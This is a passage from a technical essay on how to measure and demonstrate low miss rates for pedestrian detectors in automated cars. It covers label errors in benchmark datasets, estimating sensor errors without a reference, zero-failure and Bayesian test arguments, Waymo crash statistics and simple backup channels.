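The estimated share of wrong labels averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.1% for a collection of sketches. In ImageNet, 2,916 of 50,000 labels (5.8%) were wrong. For CIFAR-10 the share was only 0.54%, but the best model that Recht's team tested had an error rate of 1.6% on those images, so wrong labels could account for up to a third of its measured errors.

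These figures are lower bounds. When experts reviewed 1,000 ImageNet images that the method had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which suggests a total closer to 20%. In more than half of these cases, however, both the given label and the suggested one fitted the image, so those labels were not strictly wrong.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but the order changed greatly on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, the best model by the original labels, fell to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the annotators' habitual mistakes. That may be part of the reason, but the proposed corrections came from a ResNet-50, which gives it and similar models an advantage on these images. The ResNet-50 rose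 to second place.

### Audits of driving images

In driving datasets, the usual label error is an object with no label at all. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had many annotators search again for pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The original labels marked 896 pedestrians. How many they had overlooked depends on what counts as one:

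| Minimum height in the image | Regions KITTI left unlabelled on purpose | Estimated probability of being a pedestrian | Overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Included | At least 50% | 683 |
| 25 pixels | Excluded | At least 50% | 228 |
| 25 pixels | Excluded | At least 80% | 97 |
| 40 pixels | Excluded | At least 80% | 42 |

The paper's main result, that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate, corresponds to the third row and includes 109 badly placed boxes. The fourth row gives about 13% by the same calculation. Both figures are far above the miss rate a safety target would allow.

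The team has since extended the audit to other object classes and datasets. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) asked experts to count the objects missing from the original labels and those missing from the new ones.

| Dataset | Missing from original labels | Missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 13.1% | 6.1% |
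| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 41.5% | 11.6% |

KITTI's figure is so high partly because the experts also counted objects in regions that its makers had deliberately left unlabelled. The last column is more worrying, because even careful re-annotation missed between 4% and 12% of objects, so paying for better labels would not fully solve the problem.

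Results on the new labels also suggest that detectors trained on KITTI's original labels learned to ignore what the annotators ignored. One such detector, RT-DETR, had an average precision of 78.5% on the original labels but only 27.3% on the new ones. The average precision of Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%, probably because many of its supposed false alarms were real objects. The annotators ignored some objects deliberately, by convention, so RT-DETR's drop is not entirely due to mistakes.

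Penquitt and colleagues describe model rankings as largely stable across the four datasets, but these two detectors switched order on KITTI. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* similarly found that, in simulated medical tests, comparing two tests against an imperfect reference was strongly biased only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not.

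Labels for objects that a camera cannot see set a lower limit on the measured miss rate of any camera-based detector, because reporting nothing there counts as a miss. *AutoVDC* (2025) found 39 wrong annotations in a KITTI test set, some of them for objects almost completely hidden in the image.

### What better labels cost

The simplest remedy is to use more annotators. If three annotators each make independent errors on 1% of images, their majority label is wrong on about 0.03%, which is still three times the error of the model in the first example. Five annotators reduce this to about 0.001%. But if all annotators mislabel the same 0.1% of images, the error stays at about 0.1% however many are added. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* lists tiredness, lack of expertise, sensor noise and blocked views among the causes of label errors. Extra annotators help with tiredness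 and lack of expertise, but much less with sensor noise and blocked views, because every annotator sees the same image.

In the 2025 KITTI audit, annotators spent about 104 seconds marking each pedestrian and another 125 checking the box, with an average of 48 answers per box. A shorter check, with 11 answers to a single question, took 38 seconds but introduced several hundred new errors. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that low-quality correction can add more errors than it removes.

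In the 2026 audit, annotators who saw a suggested class tended to accept it. For kitchen objects in COCO, showing the suggestion raised the share of answers that agreed with it by 17 percentage points, and a statistical correction removed just over half of that increase. A team that shows annotators the model's own answer may therefore bias the labels in the model's favour.

In adjudication, experts discuss the cases on which they disagree. The experts who reviewed ImageNet spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with five for the paid workers. They initially agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest together. *Estimating System Accuracy Using Fallible Expert Ratings* cautions that such discussions do not reliably lead to the correct answer. It adds that the usual statistics of agreement between raters have no clear relationship to the accuracy of a system tested against their labels.

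Auditing only the images where the model disagrees with the label leaves few images to check, but it can lower the measured error rate and never raise it, because it misses images where the model and the label give the same wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 test images have wrong labels. The model is wrong on 500 images, including 100 of the mislabelled ones, where it matches the wrong label. It disagrees with the labels on 1,300 images, of which the model is wrong on 400 and the label is wrong on 900. A perfect audit of these removes the 900 supposed errors and confirms the other 400, so the team reports an error rate of 0.4% instead of the true 0.5%.

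Medical laboratories call this practice discrepancy analysis. According to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* made a sensible compromise by investigating the samples on which its test and the reference disagreed and reporting the findings, but leaving the accuracy figures unchanged.

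To correct the bias, the team must also audit a random sample of the images where the model and the label agree. In the example, both are wrong in 100 of these 98,700 images, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one shared error. Automatic searches for label errors don't remove the need for this audit. In the 2025 audit, the detectors used to find missing labels missed up to 66% of them, because a detector can't flag a missing label for an object it fails to detect.

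A better sensor or test can keep the annotator from making the same errors as the model. A lidar can register a pedestrian who is invisible in a dark photograph, and a biopsy can reveal a tumour that no radiologist saw. Both can still be wrong, as when a biopsy needle misses the tumour. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) notes that reference sensors for road tests must perform extremely well, and that engineers still have to label some of the data by hand.

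### Estimating sensor errors without a reference

Berk and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and Audi, therefore asked whether a car's ordinary sensors could be used to check one another. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) traces the idea to Hui and Walter, who in 1980 estimated the accuracy of medical tests without knowing which patients were ill.

The label-error formula shows how this works. Suppose a camera, a radar and a lidar each report whether a pedestrian is present, with independent errors. Let d₁₂ be the share of cases in which the camera and radar disagree, and define d₁₃ and d₂₃ in the same way for the other pairs. The formula for two imperfect sources can be rewritten as 1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂), and combining all three pairs gives the camera's error:

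1 − 2e₁ = √[(1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃)].

If the pairs disagree in 2.96%, 3.94% and 4.88% of cases, the camera's error can be calculated as 1% without any labels. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) reaches the same conclusion without probability theory, showing that three judges with independent errors can be graded exactly on a test of questions with two possible answers.

Berk and colleagues use a fuller version in which each sensor has one probability of detecting a real object and another of reporting one that isn't there. Three sensors give six unknown probabilities, and the seventh unknown is how often an object is present. The sensors can produce eight patterns of answers, and the frequencies of these patterns give seven independent values, just enough to solve for the seven unknowns. A major advantage is that the data can come from customers' cars.

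The weakness is again shared errors. Suppose all three sensors miss the pedestrian in another 1% of cases. They agree in those cases, so the formula still gives the camera an error rate of about 1%, although the true rate is now 2%.

A related problem occurs with real data. Cormack and Kołcz had 80,476 emails with one set of labels from the organisers of a spam-filter evaluation and two sets from volunteers. The two volunteer sets disagreed with each other on 10.1% of emails and with the organisers' set on 6.9% and 6.8%. From these figures, the formula gives an error of 5.3% for each volunteer set and 1.7% for the organisers' set. But Cormack and Kołcz assumed an error of only about 0.5% for the organisers, who had labelled carefully.

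The same emails probably confused both volunteers. Both disagreed with the organisers on 1,467 emails, about three times as many as expected if the organisers were right and the volunteers made mistakes independently. The formula counts part of this as the organisers' error. Nobody could tell from the counts alone whether the volunteers made the same mistakes or the organisers made more mistakes than expected.

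Berk and colleagues include dependence between sensors in their model. They state that the method finds the correct error rates if the model describes that dependence adequately, and they illustrate the method on simulated data. But modelling dependence adds unknowns, and three sensors don't provide enough information to determine them all, so engineers need more sensors or outside evidence about how errors coincide. A modest set of carefully labelled encounters could supply some of that evidence, but it would be too small for the rarest shared misses.

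### When no single label is right

Some disagreements would remain even if every annotator were careful. They have different causes, and the meaning of the error rate depends on the cause.

When a model classifies a dark shape in fog, its answer is either right or wrong, and a second sensor or a later image may show which. If seven of 11 annotators say "person", that 64% measures how people interpret the picture, not the probability that the shape is a person.

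It may be clear that a man is sitting on a kerb but unclear which class he belongs to. KITTI has separate classes for pedestrians and seated people, and another dataset could combine them, so the error rate depends on the convention used. For an FMEA row about failing to brake, the sensible convention is to count everyone the car must not hit, whatever their class in the dataset.

An image can also show two objects, each with a valid label. The test should accept either label, because otherwise a model can be marked wrong for naming the object the annotator didn't choose.

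Northcutt and colleagues left out the 1,488 flagged ImageNet images on which their workers could not agree on one label. This is reasonable for comparing models, but an occurrence figure calculated without such images would describe easier conditions than the car meets on the road. Penquitt and colleagues instead keep the annotators' answers as a soft label, such as 70% "pedestrian" and 30% "cyclist", and score how closely the model's confidence matches it. Their score is useful for checking whether a model is uncertain where the annotators are, but it is not a probability of failure.

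Soft labels show how low a measured error can go. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on 2% of the images and agree on the rest. A model that always gives the majority answer will still disagree with a randomly chosen annotator on 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6% of images. An error below 0.6% would not indicate a better model, since it could only come from luck or from learning one annotator's habits.

For a safety analysis, a range of possible miss rates is more informative than a single rate based on forced labels for unclear cases. Suppose the pedestrian team has 9,900 clear encounters and 100 with shapes that nobody can identify. The system misses 20 people in the clear encounters and ignores 60 of the unidentified shapes. The miss rate is 0.2% if none of the shapes was a person and 0.8% if all of them were. The team should enter the higher figure until another sensor or a closer look at the recordings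 shows what the shapes were.

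## How low a rate testing and operation can demonstrate

Even if every reference label is right and the pedestrian system detects everyone in the test, its miss rate may be above zero, because a longer test might have included a miss. The length of the test determines how low a rate the team can claim.

### Three divided by the number of trials

If each encounter has a failure probability p and the encounters are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

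(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

With no failures in 3,000 encounters, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000. The same rule works for hours. The chance of no failure in T hours at a rate λ is e^(−λT), so the upper limit on the rate is 3 / T. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Target | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence | Time for 1,000 cars driving non-stop |
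|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 encounters | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 encounters | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million hours | 4 months |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342 years |

The first two rows use the dry region's rate of 0.1 encounters per hour.

Braband and Schäbe give 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and remark that such totals are hard to accumulate. The IEC 61508 table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce gives the same figure for SIL 1 but 3 billion hours for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figures differ because each level covers a tenfold range of rates. 300 million hours demonstrates 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper end of SIL 4, and 3 billion hours demonstrates the lower end. Anyone who quotes such a figure should therefore state the rate as well as the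 level.

A system must be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that just meets a target of one failure in 1,000 encounters has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. With a failure rate of one in 3,000 the chance is 37%, and with one in 10,000 it is 74%.

Daniels and Tudor object that a single failure forces the team to start again, which is true if the team changes the software in response. If it leaves the software unchanged, it can plan from the start for a longer test that allows one failure. The limit is then about 4.74 / n, so the target of one in 1,000 would take 4,740 encounters.

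The rule also assumes independent trials, so the team must count encounters rather than images. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the analysis to tests that may depend on each other. In its automated-driving example, additional failures increased the amount of testing needed, and consecutive failures increased it further.

### The classic arguments against ultra-low rates

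In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method could establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They showed that standard methods require far too much testing. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as developers fix faults, did not avoid the problem. They reached the same conclusion for fault-tolerant software, whose reliability depends on separately written versions failing independently.

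In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also published in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered evidence not only from testing and growth models but also from calculations based on a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They found limits to each. Combining them supports a stronger claim than any one alone, but not one strong enough for ultra-low rates. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour had prompted the paper.

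A failure-free record gives only limited confidence that a system will keep running without failure. If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, the chance of another s hours without failure after t failure-free hours is t / (t + s). Under this assumption, a system that has run for a year without failing has only a 50% chance of getting through a second year. For 99% confidence in the next year, it would need a failure-free record of 99 years.

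These arguments apply unchanged to learned components, because the mathematics does not depend on how the software works. If anything, learned components are harder to assure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that machine learning rules out most of the established ways to gain assurance, so operational testing has to supply more of the evidence.

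Kalra and Paddock applied the same mathematics to automated driving in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Automated cars would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

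Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better cars about 43, a difference just large enough to rule out chance at that confidence level. But cars that really were 20% better would pass this test only about half the time, because the other half of the time they would, by chance, cause more than 43 deaths.

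### Starting from a justified belief

The zero-failure rule uses only the test results. Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine them with earlier evidence, expressed as a prior distribution that gives the probability of each possible failure rate. When a test produces few or no failures, the inferred failure rate depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and few assessors could justify a complete prior distribution.

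Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini and others developed for systems such as nuclear protection, requires the assessor to make only one or two statements about the failure rate. The method then uses the least favourable prior distribution that agrees with those statements.

In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that a car's fatality rate is no more than ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, 100 times better than human drivers. The claim to demonstrate is only that the car is at least as safe as they are, with a rate of at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly ε with 90% probability and just above p with 10% probability, where it is hardest to tell from an acceptable rate. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

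0.9 · e^(−εn) / (0.9 · e^(−εn) + 0.1 · e^(−pn)).

This reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of the distance that the zero-failure rule requires. Other starting beliefs give very different results:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |
| None stated (zero-failure rule) | 275 million |

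An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road test, because the method takes the stated belief as given and is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unstated. The reduction in testing is therefore justified only if there is good evidence for the 90% figure.

By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death raises the distance needed from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the standard method would need only about 435 million. Zhao and colleagues also assume that no car can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre may burst. The increase is so large because the least favourable prior then puts the 90% at that rate, at which a death would be almost impossible.

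Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% on a simpler safety subsystem without machine learning, rather than on the learned model. This subsystem might bring the car to a safe stop, and engineers can verify it by conventional means. The assessor could then ask what fraction of similarly verified systems later proved free of safety faults. This supports a belief about the car but gives little evidence of how often its camera misses a pedestrian.

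Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) set out a safety argument for a learned sensor and base confidence in it on real and simulated trials and on the development process. Assessors then list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail, such as tests that covered too few conditions. Bloomfield and colleagues describe turning these doubts into a numerical confidence as very much a research topic.

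The developer's own history would be a more direct source of prior belief. If 18 of 20 earlier models proved in use to meet a target of one miss in 10,000 encounters, 90% is a reasonable starting belief that the next model from the same process will meet it. But nobody can have such a history for the example's rate of one death in 9 billion miles, so prior belief is easiest to justify where the target is modest and testing is already practical.

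### What driverless fleets have shown

When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, had driven just over 20 million automated miles on public roads. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its published crash rates, per million miles, are far below those of human drivers:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
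|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Crash that injures a pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.34 | 93% (85% to 97%) |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals in the table follow from its crash counts if one treats the human rates as exact. The first row's interval is wide despite the high mileage because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers.

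The human rates come from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police, but makes no such correction for serious injuries. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and it counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

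Waymo has an interest in the result, so a separate analysis is valuable. For *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash narratives that companies must file with the US federal regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They counted 64 Waymo crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%).

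This is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but the two studies count different crashes over different periods. Teoh and colleagues also found an 81% reduction for crashes with injuries. Their judgements are subjective, and they still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. They could not study other driverless fleets in the same way because other companies publish little or no mileage.

Good evidence on one type of crash may not extend to another. Over 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Teoh and colleagues counted only three crashes with cyclists and estimated a rate 19% above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate.

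A low rate of fatal crashes is even harder to demonstrate. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their 50 million miles, which puts the 95% upper limit at 3 / 50 = 0.06 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 0.022, so this result could not show that the cars had fewer fatal crashes per mile. Waymo's current total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes one unchanging system and no deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

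### From crashes per mile to missed pedestrians

These are strong results for the whole vehicle, but a crash rate does not show how often the camera system fails to report a pedestrian, which is the number an FMEA team would need to rate that failure.

Most of the crashes had little to do with what the car failed to detect. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo vehicle was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes they counted. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the other vehicle ran into the Waymo.

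Many perception errors also never lead to a crash, so the crash record alone doesn't show how often they occur. Suppose that a Waymo car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 10 miles, or about 27 million times in 271.3 million miles. About seven crashes in those miles injured a pedestrian. If the perception system caused all seven, and every missed pedestrian was injured, it missed about one pedestrian in 4 million. If only one miss in 1,000 led to an injury, the same seven crashes would mean that it missed about one in 4,000.

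The company could narrow this range by checking its recordings for pedestrians whom the perception system reported late or not at all. Without this check, the company can use the fleet figure to support a claim about how often the car injures pedestrians, but not to assign an occurrence rating to its model. Another carmaker using the same model with fewer sensors could not adopt the fleet's crash rate.

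### Do the old model's miles count?

Developers rarely leave a model unchanged for 271 million miles. Daniels and Tudor hold that a reliability claim covers only the software version tested, running on the same hardware. After any change, the mileage count returns to zero unless the developer can justify treating the earlier data as still valid.

One argument for still counting miles driven before a model update is that the safety of the whole car depends mainly on a subsystem that has not changed. If a conventional emergency stop prevents most of the harm, the car's accident rate may stay roughly constant while its learned parts change. Zhao and colleagues use this argument as a first approximation, but note that a new model makes different mistakes, which the emergency stop may handle less well.

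They also calculate how much an old record is worth when the assessor is nearly sure that the new version is no worse. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence in the earlier example. The new version then needs this many fatality-free miles of its own:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
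| 80% | 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the 69 million that the old one needed from scratch, because the two calculations start from different beliefs. The old version had its own 90% prior, whereas the new one has only the comparison with its predecessor. In the least favourable case, the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is unsafe, which no number of good miles by the old version can rule out.

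If the team kept the sensor recordings from 3,000 encounters, it can run a new perception model on them and count the misses instead of collecting new encounters. It has to do this rerun because the old model's success is not evidence that the new one will succeed. The team must keep these recordings out of training, and it should not try dozens of versions on them until one passes. The method is less suitable for the whole car, because a car that brakes earlier would have changed what the pedestrian did next.

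Waymo instead pools the miles of all its software releases. It argues that the pooled data measure how its service has affected safety so far, and that studies of earlier technologies, such as automatic emergency braking, have even pooled data from different manufacturers. It assesses each new release separately before deployment. Teoh and colleagues consider their 68% reduction consistent with the 64% and 55% found in earlier studies. They take this as a sign that Waymo has maintained its level of safety.

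A stable record across releases is evidence about the process that produces them and could support a prior belief about the next release, but it cannot rule out a bad one. At Waymo's average rate, the expected number of crashes with serious injury or death in 10 million miles is about 0.1. For a release ten times as dangerous, the expected number is about one, and the chance of no such crash is still about one in three.

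### Modest targets and a simple backup

Engineers who use failure probabilities mostly accept these limits. Littlewood wrote in 2000 that only relatively modest reliability levels can be justified scientifically. A target failure probability between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 is achievable, as Sizewell B showed for conventional software. Demonstrating this for the pedestrian system would require 3,000 to 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Accelerated simulation can reduce the number of runs needed to demonstrate lower probabilities, but only if the simulator is accurate.

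Conservative Bayesian inference is also easier to defend at this level. If the developer's history justifies 90% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the team can demonstrate a rate of one in 1,000 with about 830 encounters instead of 3,000.

Testing can demonstrate a low failure rate only if the system achieves it. The pedestrian system in the dry region misses 2% of people, which is 20 times the easier target and 200 times the harder one. More testing would only confirm that the system has to improve before it can meet either target.

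Even if a later version achieves one miss in 10,000 encounters, at 0.1 encounters per hour its rate is 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, ten times the upper limit for SIL 2. Supporters of modest targets propose to make up this factor of ten through the architecture, for example with a radar that triggers the brakes when the camera system misses someone. Two learned detectors often miss the same person, so engineers cannot simply multiply their failure probabilities.

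*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way around this problem, which is to pair the learned channel with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. The assessor estimates the probability that the backup contains any. The pair can fail only if the learned channel fails and the backup is faulty. If the learned channel fails on one demand in 10,000 and the backup has a one-in-100 chance of containing a fault, the probability that the pair fails is at most one in a million per demand, even if the fault defeats the backup every time the learned channel fails. This bound requires the assessor's doubts about the two channels to be unrelated. It also covers only the backup's design, so it leaves out failures such as a radar with faultless software receiving too weak an echo from a child.

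Adding the radar as a backup reduces the amount of testing only if the evidence for the radar comes from somewhere else, such as conventional verification of a simple design. To show by testing alone that the radar catches nine in ten of the pedestrians whom the model misses, the team needs at least 29 such misses, with the radar catching every one. If the model misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the team would have to record about 290,000 encounters to collect them. Testing the pair directly against a target of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters.
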